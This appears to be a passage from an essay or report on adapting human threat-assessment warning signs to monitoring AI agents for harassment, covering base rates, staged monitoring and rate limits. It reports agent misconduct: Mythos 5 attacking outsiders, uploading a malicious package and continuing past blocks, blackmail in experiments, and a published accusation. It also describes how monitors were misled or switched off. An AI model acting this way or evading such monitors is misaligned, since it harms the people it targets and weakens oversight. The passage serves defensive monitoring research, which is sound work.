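Careless answers may have inflated the ratios. The questionnaire asked participants about their relationship to the victim at the beginning and again at the end, with 16 possible answers. The researchers removed 88 of the 345 participants because their two answers differed. Since about a quarter of participants answered inconsistently, some of those who passed the check were probably careless too. Anyone who clicked yes to most questions would appear both to have been violent and to have shown many warning signs.

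The violent group also looks odd. Its members were more likely than the peaceful ones to be married (90% against 64%) and to have a graduate degree (38% against 16%), which is unexpected given most research on violence. Twenty-four of the 133 reported an actual or attempted homicide. These answers may be true, or they may reflect careless clicking. Even honest participants already knew whether they had become violent when they described what came before, and a man who hit his neighbour may remember earlier brooding as planning.

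The wording of the survey questions also affects how well the signs apply to agents. The question on novel aggression covered first acts of aggression or violence before the threat, so it partly uses violence to predict violence, and nothing in an agent's conduct really corresponds to it. The question on energy bursts covered feeling more energetic as well as doing more of anything related to the target. Of the three signs that stayed in the regression, only pathway behaviour can be measured in an agent's log in roughly the same form as in the survey.

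### School shooters and terrorist attackers

Comparisons of known attackers with other people who had caused concern have found larger differences. *Some Warning Behaviors Discriminate Between School Shooters and Other Students of Concern* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2014) studied the nine people who attacked German secondary schools with lethal weapons between 1999 and 2010, and compared them with 31 students who had alarmed the authorities but had no serious intention of attacking. In 2019, Meloy and another team compared 33 terrorist attackers in North America with 23 people who had worried national security officials but had not attacked anyone.

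| Sign | School attackers | Other students | Likelihood ratio | Among terrorist attackers, compared with non-attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | 9 of 9 | 2 of 31 | 15.5 | More common |
| Fixation | 8 of 8 | 5 of 31 | 6.2 | No clear difference |
| Identification | 9 of 9 | 3 of 31 | 10.3 | More common |
| Novel aggression | 5 of 9 | 1 of 31 | 17.2 | No clear difference |
| Energy burst | 2 of 9 | 0 of 31 | – | More common |
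| Leakage | 9 of 9 | 28 of 31 | 1.1 | No clear difference |
| Last resort | 7 of 9 | 0 of 31 | – | More common |
| Direct threat | 1 of 9 | 12 of 31 | 0.3 | Less common |

The dashes mark signs that none of the other students showed, so their ratios can't be calculated. The remaining ratios are very uncertain. Even a sign seen in all nine attackers could have a true sensitivity of about two-thirds.

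Leakage had the highest ratio of any sign in the survey but almost no predictive value in the school study. Most of the students had come to the authorities' attention because they had said or written something threatening, so nearly all of them had leaked. Leakage therefore couldn't do much to distinguish the students who went on to cause harm from those who didn't, and direct threats had the same problem in the survey. Leakage may still be an excellent way to find cases.

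Fixation appears to be a strong predictor of harm in the school data, but its ratio is lower than those for pathway behaviour, identification and novel aggression. In the terrorism study it made no clear difference. Although fixation is common among attackers, many people who never attack anyone are fixated too. If the same is true of agents, attention to one person would be a reasonable way to choose which logs to read but a poor way to judge whether harm is close. Counting only actions that the task didn't require may work better, since it removes much of the innocent interest that the survey question included, but the human data can't confirm this hypothesis.

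### Hand-picked controls and hindsight

The school figures also depend on who was left out. To make the contrast as sharp as possible, Meloy and colleagues excluded any student whom police, psychiatrists or other experts had judged even mildly risky, and any case in which an intervention had helped prevent an attack. An expert who learned that a student had drawn up an attack plan would have been unlikely to call him harmless. The exclusions therefore removed many of the students most likely to show pathway behaviour without attacking, which are the cases assessors most need help with.

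Researchers could easily make the same mistake with agents. Suppose they compared ten agents that had harassed someone with a thousand that were sorting invoices. Almost any sign would seem to predict harassment, even searching the web for a person's name. In a fair comparison, the agents that had not harassed anyone would also have dealt with a difficult person, preferably one who had refused them something.

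Another problem is that the non-attackers in the 2019 study included both people who had never intended an attack and people whom the authorities had successfully managed, as Allely and Wicks point out in *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*. Some of the people the authorities managed may have been heading for an attack, but the results count their warning signs as false alarms. The TRAP-18 is an assessment guide that adds ten slower-changing characteristics, such as a personal grievance or a failed career, to the eight warning behaviours.

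The TRAP-18 also performed well in a German comparison of Islamist attackers with people convicted of non-violent offences such as spreading propaganda or financing terrorism. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (Bastiaens, van Prooijen and Jelicic, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 65% and a false positive rate of 5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 13. When the researchers dropped the ten slower characteristics and weighted the warning behaviours, sensitivity rose to 80% and the false positive rate to 7%. Recent conduct was therefore enough to separate the groups, which is encouraging for assessing agents, since they have little personal history. However, Allely and Wicks report that the comparison group included nine people who had taken part in acts of war or used weapons of war abroad, because no court had proved that they had tried to kill anyone. Misplaced cases like these can make a good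 sign look less accurate than it is.

Hindsight bias is harder to remove than a badly chosen control group. The coders in the school study knew which students had attacked, and they settled each judgement by consensus, so there is no kappa (a measure of agreement between coders) to report. A coder who knows that a boy later shot his teachers may read his black coat and poetry as identification with earlier killers, but overlook the same things in a boy who never attacked anyone.

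In their study of 11 German school attacks, Ahlig and colleagues tried to limit hindsight bias by counting only behaviour that someone else had noticed before the attack, dated from the day that person became aware of it. Two of them separately coded 1,141 behaviours and reached a very high kappa of 0.89. But they also allowed some failures to act to count as signs. For example, a student's failure to respond when others attacked him could count as fixation on injustice. It seems unlikely that anyone would have recorded that as a warning at the time. The high kappa doesn't rule out hindsight bias, because two coders who both know the outcome can make the same mistake. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate.

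Missing information is another problem. Allely and Wicks describe a study of known lone attackers in which researchers working from public sources had to mark 12 of the 18 TRAP-18 items "unknown" more often than present or absent. Fixation, leakage and energy bursts were among the 12. Three of the attackers met the criteria for neither monitoring nor active management. Agents should be easier to study where information about people is missing, because a complete log can show that a sign was absent, while a news report that doesn't mention a man's letters is weak evidence that he wrote none.

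### A checklist tested on new cases

Some of the most reassuring evidence that warning signs can predict harm by people comes from LATERAN-IT, a German police checklist for Islamist attacks. Its developers compared the prosecution files of 48 people who had helped plan or carry out an attack with those of 52 suspects who had shown some warning signals, which could be preparations or remarks, but turned out to be innocent. Bastiaens and colleagues report that the attackers showed an average of 12 signals and the innocent suspects three. The developers kept the 16 criteria that separated the groups and gave extra weight to three of them. At the cut-off for high risk, the checklist had a sensitivity of 85% and a false positive rate of 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8.5.

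Those figures come from the same cases the developers used to choose the criteria, which usually makes a test look more accurate than it is. If you try enough criteria on 100 people, some will separate the groups by luck. But a later study confirmed the results on cases that were not used in development. The innocent suspects are also a much better comparison group than ordinary members of the public, because an assessor would have had to make a decision about them.

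The result is still partly circular, because prosecutors and judges presumably relied on some of the same conduct when they decided who was innocent. A suspect with many signals was therefore more likely to end up in the guilty group. The researchers also scored finished cases. All 11 group studies of the TRAP-18 that Allely and Wicks found used finished cases too, and Meloy, who developed the guide, was an author of six. A good record on finished cases makes it plausible that a checklist would work on open ones, but nobody can be sure until assessors have filled it in before learning the outcome.

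### Predicting further stalking

Research on stalking comes closer to real prediction because the outcome is much more common. Assessors use structured professional judgement tools to rate, among other things, the person's risk of continuing to stalk.

One such tool is the Guidelines for Stalking Assessment and Management (SAM). *An Examination of Predictive Validity and Change in Risk Factors for Stalking* summarises two follow-up studies. In one, a researcher used case files to score 146 people charged with stalking-related offences, about 30% of whom stalked again over a typical follow-up of six years. The rating for continued stalking scored 0.76 on AUROC, the ranking measure that Tian and Rizoiu used (chance gives 0.5). The other study covered 100 Canadian offenders with mental illness, 45% of whom stalked again. The assessors' overall ratings were not significantly associated with stalking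 after 5, 10 or 20 years, but the total score on the list was modestly associated with it after 20 years.

Another tool, the Stalking Risk Profile, uses different lists for different types of stalker. Its main validation study followed 241 people, all referred to a community clinic, for an average of about four years. According to the developers' website, assessors completed some of the profiles when people attended the clinic, and researchers scored the others later from files. The profiles completed at the clinic are closer to a real forecast than anything in the school or terrorism studies. But the outcomes came from police databases, which miss stalking that victims don't report. Treatment at the clinic may also have prevented some of what the assessors predicted. *The Predictive Validity of the Stalking Risk Profile in Everyday Practice* (2026) examines 217 Australian adults referred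 to the same kind of service.

The people in these studies had all already come to the attention of courts or clinics. The tools may help to decide which known stalkers will persist, but this research can't show that they would pick a stalker out of the general population. A monitor that reads every agent's log has to do that kind of screening. The stalking tools are a closer match for the step after an agent is flagged, when someone has to judge whether an agent that has ignored one refusal will ignore the next.

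The stalking studies also suggest that research on agents could start with continued contact after a refusal. This should be far more common than a published attack, so researchers could collect enough cases to measure how well the warning signs predict it.

### What the evidence on agents amounts to

The case for using these signs on agents still rests mainly on analogy and a few incidents. The matplotlib attack, the AISI exercise and the Fedora case show which signs came before trouble, but not how often the same signs appear when no trouble follows. Many coding agents have probably looked up a reviewer after a rejection and then moved on to another project. Without their logs, nobody can calculate the false positive rate of treating that search as a warning sign.

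Reports of even the harmful cases are scattered. In November 2026, Matias asked whether anyone was collecting examples and said he expected both directed and unintentional harassment by agents to become more common. Research on human attackers began with a list of known cases. A sensible first step here too would be a public register of agent incidents, with logs where operators will release them.

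Existing experiments provide data for one likelihood ratio, and it is discouraging. In the blackmail test on small models, Ministral's reasoning mentioned the affair as leverage almost as often in harmless runs as in harmful ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.01. Someone who read only the harmful runs would have mistaken these mentions for a perfect warning sign.

The simulated hacking exercises run by Järviniemi and colleagues could give more useful figures. The runs in which Mythos 5 left outsiders alone are nearly ideal controls for the runs in which it tried to attack one, because the model and the kind of task are the same. Raters could check whether the harmful runs contained more research on the outsider before the attempt. The result would apply to agents that use people to get into a network, but might not hold for an agent that a reviewer has just turned down.

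Likelihood ratios measured in people can't substitute for ones measured in agents, because a ratio depends on how often harmless cases show the sign, and for agents that varies with the model and its instructions. If a model looks up everybody it writes to, its search for the photographer's employer doesn't help predict harm. Another model may run such a search only when it is trying to bypass her.

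### A study that would settle it

In a proper test, one panel would first decide which logs ended in an attack, meaning an act that coerces or harms a person. The panel would read only the logs' final acts. If it also saw the earlier searches and notes, it might judge an ambiguous email more harshly because the agent had been researching the recipient.

Each log that ends in harm needs to be matched with at least one that ends without harm, from an agent that used the same model, had the same kind of task and also met a refusal. The harmless logs should include difficult cases, such as a reporter's agent investigating a property developer or a tenant's agent delivering court papers. In a simulation, researchers can produce the matches by restoring the agent to the moment of the refusal and running it many times from there. Some runs will end in harm and some won't, and no real person has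 to receive the agent's emails.

Raters should see only what a monitor could have seen before the harm. If an agent published its accusation 40 actions after the refusal, the researchers might cut the log at action 30. They would cut the matching harmless log at the same point, so that raters couldn't guess the outcome from where a log stops. Two raters would score each log without knowing how it ended, and the researchers could then report how well they agreed on each sign, measured by kappa.

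The researchers would have to fix the signs and thresholds before they see the results. If they instead tested 20 worthless signs and kept any that passed the usual 5% significance test, they would keep one on average. They might define fixation as at least five actions that are aimed at one person and that the task didn't require. They might define repeated contact as any message sent after a refusal, either through a new account or to someone with no power to decide.

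The final test should be run on models that weren't used to build the measure, and preferably with different operators and tasks too. Holding back some runs of the same model isn't enough, because a thousand runs of one model with one personality file may resemble a thousand interviews with the same man. A sign that works on all of them may be specific to that model.

Testing these signs requires larger samples than most human studies have. If a sign appears in 24 of 40 harmful logs and 6 of 40 harmless ones, its likelihood ratio is 4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.7. With 200 logs of each kind and the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 2.8 to 5.7. Confirming a low false positive rate takes even more data. A sign that never appears in 300 harmless logs probably has a false positive rate below 1%, but that may not be low enough for a monitor that reads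 every log.

Simulations aren't enough on their own, because models often recognise a test and may behave better in one. A second stage would run the monitor silently on agents doing ordinary work and record the signs as they appeared. A separate check would hold any harmful message just before it was sent, and the attempt would count as a harmful outcome even though nobody received the message. If this check is reliable, the operator can wait until the agent tries to send the message, whereas assessors of people usually have to intervene long before the last step.

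The signs should also have to predict harm better than a simpler method, in which a capable model reads the same shortened log, with no list of warning behaviours, and estimates the chance that the agent will harm someone in its next ten actions. If its estimates are as accurate as those based on the signs, the main remaining reason to use the signs would be that a reviewer can check "three messages after a refusal" against the log more easily than an estimate of 12%.

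## False alarms, and what to do when a flag is raised

The calculations below use rates from studies of people, because no such rates exist for agents doing ordinary work. They only illustrate how a warning sign performs when harm is rare, and don't estimate how many agents are dangerous.

### A million runs

Suppose agents carry out a million runs in a month, and in 10 of them the agent targets a person. A monitor checks for one sign, which appears in 67% of harmful runs and 31% of harmless ones. These are the rates of fixation that Almond and colleagues found among violent and peaceful people in their survey.

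| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | about 306,000 |
| Not flagged | 3 | about 694,000 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |

The right-hand column uses the unrounded rate of 30.6%. Only about one flag in 46,000 is correct. Calculating with odds gives the same result, since they start at about 1 to 100,000 and multiplying them by the sign's likelihood ratio of 2.2 improves them to about 1 to 46,000. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing one month's flags would take about 25,500 hours, or a year's work for 15 people. Three of the ten harmful runs would not be flagged.

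Stronger warning signs would still produce too many false alarms. With the survey's rates for leakage (61% and 14%), the monitor would catch 6 harmful runs and wrongly flag 137,000. A monitor as accurate as LATERAN-IT, the German police checklist, would catch 8 or 9 and wrongly flag 100,000.

A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 harmful runs can raise at most 9 false flags among the 999,990 harmless ones if at least half of its flags are to be right. That is a false positive rate of about 9 in a million and a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. The highest ratio in the study of German school attackers was about 17. To be reasonably confident that a sign's false positive rate was as low as 9 in a million, an operator would have to test it on roughly 330,000 harmless logs and see no false flags.

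### A pool already under suspicion

The same weak sign is much more useful when harm is common. In the AISI exercise, 10 of the 122 runs (8%) included actions against outsiders. If we treat those 10 as the harmful runs, the sign would flag about 7 of them and 34 of the other 112, so each flagged run would be about 16% likely to be harmful. The result also depends on which runs are included. Anthropic counted nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5, and among those 43 alone, a flagged run would be about 37% likely to be harmful.

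A reviewer who read the 41 flagged runs first would find two-thirds of the harmful ones after a third of the reading. A sign like this can therefore help decide which logs to read first, but the 81 unflagged runs would still contain about three more harmful ones, so the reviewer couldn't skip them.

Signs of this strength are therefore suitable for sorting cases already flagged for another reason, such as a complaint from the target, a blocked message or odd network traffic, but not for screening every run. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre similarly assesses people whom somebody has referred to it, rather than screening everyone's post.

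### Harmless runs that look bad

Some kinds of legitimate work would trigger the signs again and again. In most cases, one more fact would settle the matter.

| Type of run | Why it looks suspicious | Fact that would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistant | Dozens of messages a day to one person | The recipient is the user, who can switch the messages off and hasn't asked for fewer |
| Care monitoring | Checks on one person day and night, and alerts to relatives | The person being watched has agreed, and can withdraw |
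| Customer dispute | Repeated demands and an angry account of a wrong | An invoice supports the sum, and the messages go to the company's complaints address |
| Due diligence | Searches through one person's past | A named transaction requires the check, and the results go only to the client |
| Journalism | Research on one person and contact with former colleagues | A named editor is responsible for the story and confirms the line of inquiry |
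| Fiction | Threats, obsession, plans for revenge | The text goes only into the user's draft, and no action reaches a real person |
| Reporting wrongdoing | An accusation against a named person, sent to a third party | The log contains the evidence, and the recipient is entitled to receive such reports |

Evidence that clears a flag must come from outside the agent's own account of what it is doing. If the text appears to be fiction, the monitor should check where it is being sent, because Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as a character in an exercise.

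Care monitoring is the hardest case to judge. A daughter who wants to know whether her father has fallen and a man who wants to know where his wife is could set up nearly identical agents, and both could describe the purpose as care. The watched person's consent distinguishes the two, but only if it reaches the agent's monitor through a channel the operator doesn't control. If the watched person can't consent, as may happen with a father who has dementia, a human has to review the case.

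Exemptions can also hide harmful runs. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. It replayed three of them through the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before an agent carries it out. The classifier would have blocked 66% of one model's actions and 55% of another's, but only 7% of a third's. Anthropic suggests that the third run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and that the classifier had been instructed not to block activity that belongs in one. A blanket exemption for journalists could fail in the same way, so it seems better to clear a particular search or message than to exempt the whole profession.

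### Three stages

A monitor can spend very little on most runs and a lot on a few. The arrangement has three stages:

1. Software counts every run's contacts with each target, noting which of them came after a refusal or through a new account.
2. For runs above some count, a capable model reads the full trajectory. It looks for a reason for each contact, for the agent's response to any refusal, and for accusations that nothing in the log supports.
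3. A person reads the relevant passages together with the operator's instructions, and decides what to do.

Suppose each of the first two stages passes on 90% of the harmful runs it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. The count passes on 9 harmful runs and 10,000 harmless ones from the million. The model then passes on 8 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones, so the human reviewer has 108 logs to read, about one in 13 of them harmful.

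The second 1% is doubtful because the two rates multiply only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. They probably aren't, because the 10,000 harmless runs that the count flags include those for the reporters, the carers and the people arguing over invoices, which look suspicious to a model as well. If the model wrongly passes on 20% of them, the reviewer receives about 2,000 logs, and only one in 250 is harmful. A harmful run also has to be flagged at both stages to reach the reviewer, so adding a stage can only lower the number that do.

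The stages are more likely to err independently if they use different evidence. In one test from Anthropic's assessment, a monitor that reads logs afterwards flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions in the incident where Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The agent's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the whole environment as simulated. When the testers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the flag rate rose to about 50%. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have found nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Neither version of the log is enough by itself, so an operator could reasonably run the monitor on both and have a person look when the results disagree.

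### Selective auditing in practice

The same assessment contains the largest published example of staged reading. After finding the incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents (seven runs in total) again, and no others as serious.

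The first scan looked for something the harm requires, a connection to an outside system, rather than a suspicious sign. An agent can't attack a system it isn't connected to, so this scan should miss few real cases. An equivalent scan for harassment would look for any message, post or form that reaches somebody outside the operator's organisation. This kind of filter still has to cover the right logs. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set that also had internet access.

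*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a version that can stop an action before it happens. Simple rules select actions for inspection, based on either a single action or a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and then sending something out. A model then reads the selected action along with what came before it. The test used 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them harmful.

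| Method | Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules, then model | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules, then model | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned system used 69% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for, but on balance it missed seven more harmful runs. Its false positive rate of 5.9% is much less certain than the table suggests, because it represents only 4 of 68 runs. On a separate validation set, the system wrongly flagged 8 of 33 runs (24.2%). Fourteen of its 59 correct detections occurred only because the model's provider refused to process the log, which the researchers counted as a flag.

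More than half of the test runs were harmful, so 59 of the system's 63 flags were right. At the same rates, it would catch about 7 harmful runs in the million and wrongly flag 59,000 harmless ones. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 both to audit actions and to revise the rules and audit instructions. They kept a revision if it improved the detection rate minus the false positive rate, with a small penalty for cost. This score doesn't account for how rare harmful runs are. A change that caught 10 percentage points more harmful runs and flagged 9 points more harmless ones would count as progress, but in the million runs it would mean one extra catch and 90,000 extra false alarms.

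Anthropic also has Claude assess its own conversations as a first pass. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a short instruction, added after each response, that has Claude judge whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the comparison is with another classifier rather than with known harm, it can't reveal cases that both miss. The method is mainly meant to detect misuse by people, so it is more relevant to a man using an agent to pursue his former partner than to an agent that has drifted from its task.

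Human readers remain the scarcest part of any such system. After its July incident, AISI combined automated scanning of the transcripts with manual analysis by experts. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that the review covered 212,840 messages. At ten seconds a message, one person would need almost 15 working weeks to read them all. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to analyse when it investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It delegated much of the analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents". In a large case, then, models like the one used in the second stage may also do part of the work of the third.

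### Monitors that read internal activity

A model's internal activity is another source of evidence. Before a model produces a word, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns these into readable text. An autoencoder learns to compress something and then rebuild the original from the compressed version, which in this tool is ordinary language.

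*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic is putting more work into reading models' internal activity. As models improve, they do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Monitors that read only outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch less. Lindsey reports that translating internal activity into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that do this, but that the tools aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

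When an agent is writing to someone who has refused, this kind of monitoring might show whether the model had registered the refusal, even if its written reasoning never mentions it. Its mistakes should also differ from those of a monitor that the agent's reasoning can persuade, so it would be useful as an extra stage even if it were no more accurate. But nobody has published how often it would raise a false alarm about an agent pursuing a person. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes more generally that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

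### How likely does harm have to be?

How sure an operator should be before acting depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged run is harmful, *C* the cost of a false alarm and *H* the harm from a miss. If the operator acts, it wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*. If it does nothing, harm of size *H* follows with probability *p*. Acting is the better choice on average when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

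*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If wrongly detaining a man is a tenth as bad as failing to stop an assault, the authorities should detain him only when the chance that he will commit one is at least 1/11, or about 9%. Holding an agent's email does far less harm than detaining a person, so the operator can act on much weaker evidence. The table assumes a harm of £10,000 and uses invented costs.

| Response | Cost if it was unnecessary | Act if harm is more likely than |
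|---|---|---|
| A model reads the full log | 10p | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hold one message until a person has read it | £2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Pause the agent for a day | £200 | 2% |
| Close the operator's account | £2,000 | 17% |

A monitor therefore needs a separate threshold for each response. A flag from the million runs has a 1 in 46,000 chance of being right, which justifies only having a model read the log. A flag from the pool where 8% of runs are harmful has a 16% chance of being right, which is high enough to justify pausing the agent but slightly too low to justify closing the account. At 10p a log, having a model read all million runs would cost £100,000 and could prevent at most £100,000 of harm. If models become much cheaper, the operator may be able to drop the first stage and have a model read every log.

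Pausing an action also lets people see whether the agent gives up or tries another way. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent sees the reason and may try something else, and after three blocks in a row the user has to decide. In a limited number of replays of the hacking incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. If the history society held its agent's email to the photographer's manager, and the agent then drafted one to her colleague, the society would have good reason to pause the agent itself instead of only holding its messages.

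Whoever pauses the agent should save its log and memory files before changing anything. If the agent has already sent messages, the operator should also tell the recipient that they came from an agent, and explain who runs it and how to make it stop.

### Costs the formula leaves out

The formula gives the thousandth false alarm the same weight as the first. A reviewer who checked 100 flags a day from the million runs would see a real case about once every 460 working days, or roughly every two years. By then, most people would probably be approving messages by reflex, and the third stage would no longer work as a check. An operator can test for this by occasionally inserting a known harmful log and checking whether reviewers notice it, much as airport security systems insert images of weapons into real scans.

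False alarms can also lead people to switch a monitor off. Anthropic says it doesn't use its cyber classifiers or the auto-mode classifier in hacking exercises because they flag too much there. This is understandable, since nearly everything in such an exercise looks like an attack. But all four incidents happened in these exercises, and Anthropic later replayed three of them and found that the cyber classifiers would have blocked all three.

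Holding a message can do harm when it has a deadline. If a tenant's agent has to deliver court papers by five o'clock, holding them until the next morning could lose her the case. An agent that reports wrongdoing raises a different problem, because the person who reviews its message may be the one it accuses. The operator should decide in advance who reads such messages, and should never send them to anyone named in them.

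Monitoring also intrudes on the privacy of bystanders. To count contacts per target, the monitor has to keep an entry on everyone an agent writes to or looks up. If each of the million runs involves three people, and few of them appear twice, the monitor will hold almost three million entries to protect the targets of ten runs. A leak would reveal who had dealt with a debt collector, a clinic or a reporter.

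To reduce the damage, the operator can replace each address with a scrambled code and keep no message text, since the first stage needs only a count. This prevents casual browsing, but someone with the key and a list of addresses to try could still identify people. The operator can also delete entries after a few weeks without contact. It should keep records of refusals for longer, as companies already do with the addresses of people who have unsubscribed.

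Deciding who should hold the records is harder. If each operator keeps its own, no one holds a large file, but nobody notices when agents from five operators pursue the same woman. A shared register would reveal that, but it would also be a searchable list of targets with their recent contact details. For now, separate records seem better, together with an easy way for targets to complain to the companies that supply the models.

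### Plain rules

A sceptic could object that most of this system is unnecessary. An operator could instead impose three rules, without anyone having to decide whether an agent was fixated or had a grievance: stop contacting a person who has refused, cap the number of messages to any one person, and require approval before publishing anything about a named individual.

Rules like these also avoid the base-rate problem. Warning signs are used to predict harm, and most predictions that a rare event will happen are wrong. Because a cap forbids the conduct itself, the software only has to check whether a message is the sixth that day. The cap will sometimes block a useful sixth message, but these errors are easy to see and the cap is easy to adjust.

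Experience with agents supports the idea. *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week laboratory trial in which an agent told to check email and respond when appropriate kept answering the same messages because it had no instruction about when to stop. The researchers first asked it to devise its own way of tracking replies, then restricted it to unread emails. Approval rules are also useful beyond harassment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. A rule requiring approval before submission would catch a single form like this, which a count of contacts would miss.

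The rules would have prevented different amounts of harm in the cases described earlier.

| Case | Rule that applies | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 messages from Chris Boyd's software | Cap | Stops most of them |
| The matplotlib article | Approval before publishing | Holds the article, provided the operator reads it |
| The AISI pull request | Stop after a refusal | Stops the campaign after the public warning, but not the first malicious submission |
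| The debt collector's agent | Cap | Limits the messages, although the concentration measure scored it near zero |
| The blackmail experiments | None | One private email, to someone who has refused nothing |
| A man using an agent to pursue a woman | Stop after a refusal | Blocks the email, if he can't switch the rule off |

The three rules did well here, and they would take only an afternoon to write. The debt collector's row is the best example, because a cap protects the man who owes £900 whether or not the agent's conduct counts as fixation. On this evidence, an operator with a limited budget should put the rules in place before building a monitor for warning signs.

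The software that sends the messages should enforce the rules, so that they don't depend on the model following instructions. An explicit prohibition in its notes failed to stop Mythos 5 in 3 of 25 simulated attacks. Some operators can't be relied on to enforce the rules either. The matplotlib operator usually replied to his agent by telling it not to ask him, and he might have approved the article without opening it. A man using an agent to pursue a woman would approve its messages. In such cases, the company that supplies the model or the messaging account would have to apply the limits.

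The rules also depend on judgements that simple software can't make. For example, "Please direct this to my solicitor" refuses further contact but "not this week" doesn't, and an article can identify a person without naming them. A model has to interpret such cases, and it will sometimes raise false alarms and sometimes miss real warning signs.

The warning signs are most useful after a rule has blocked something, when they can help a reviewer decide which case to read first. Suppose two agents each try to send a message after a refusal. One is repeating a reminder because the mail system failed to record the reply. The other has opened a new account, searched for the recipient's employer and saved a note that the recipient is acting out of spite. Both have broken the same rule, but a reviewer with twenty blocked messages should read the second agent's log first.
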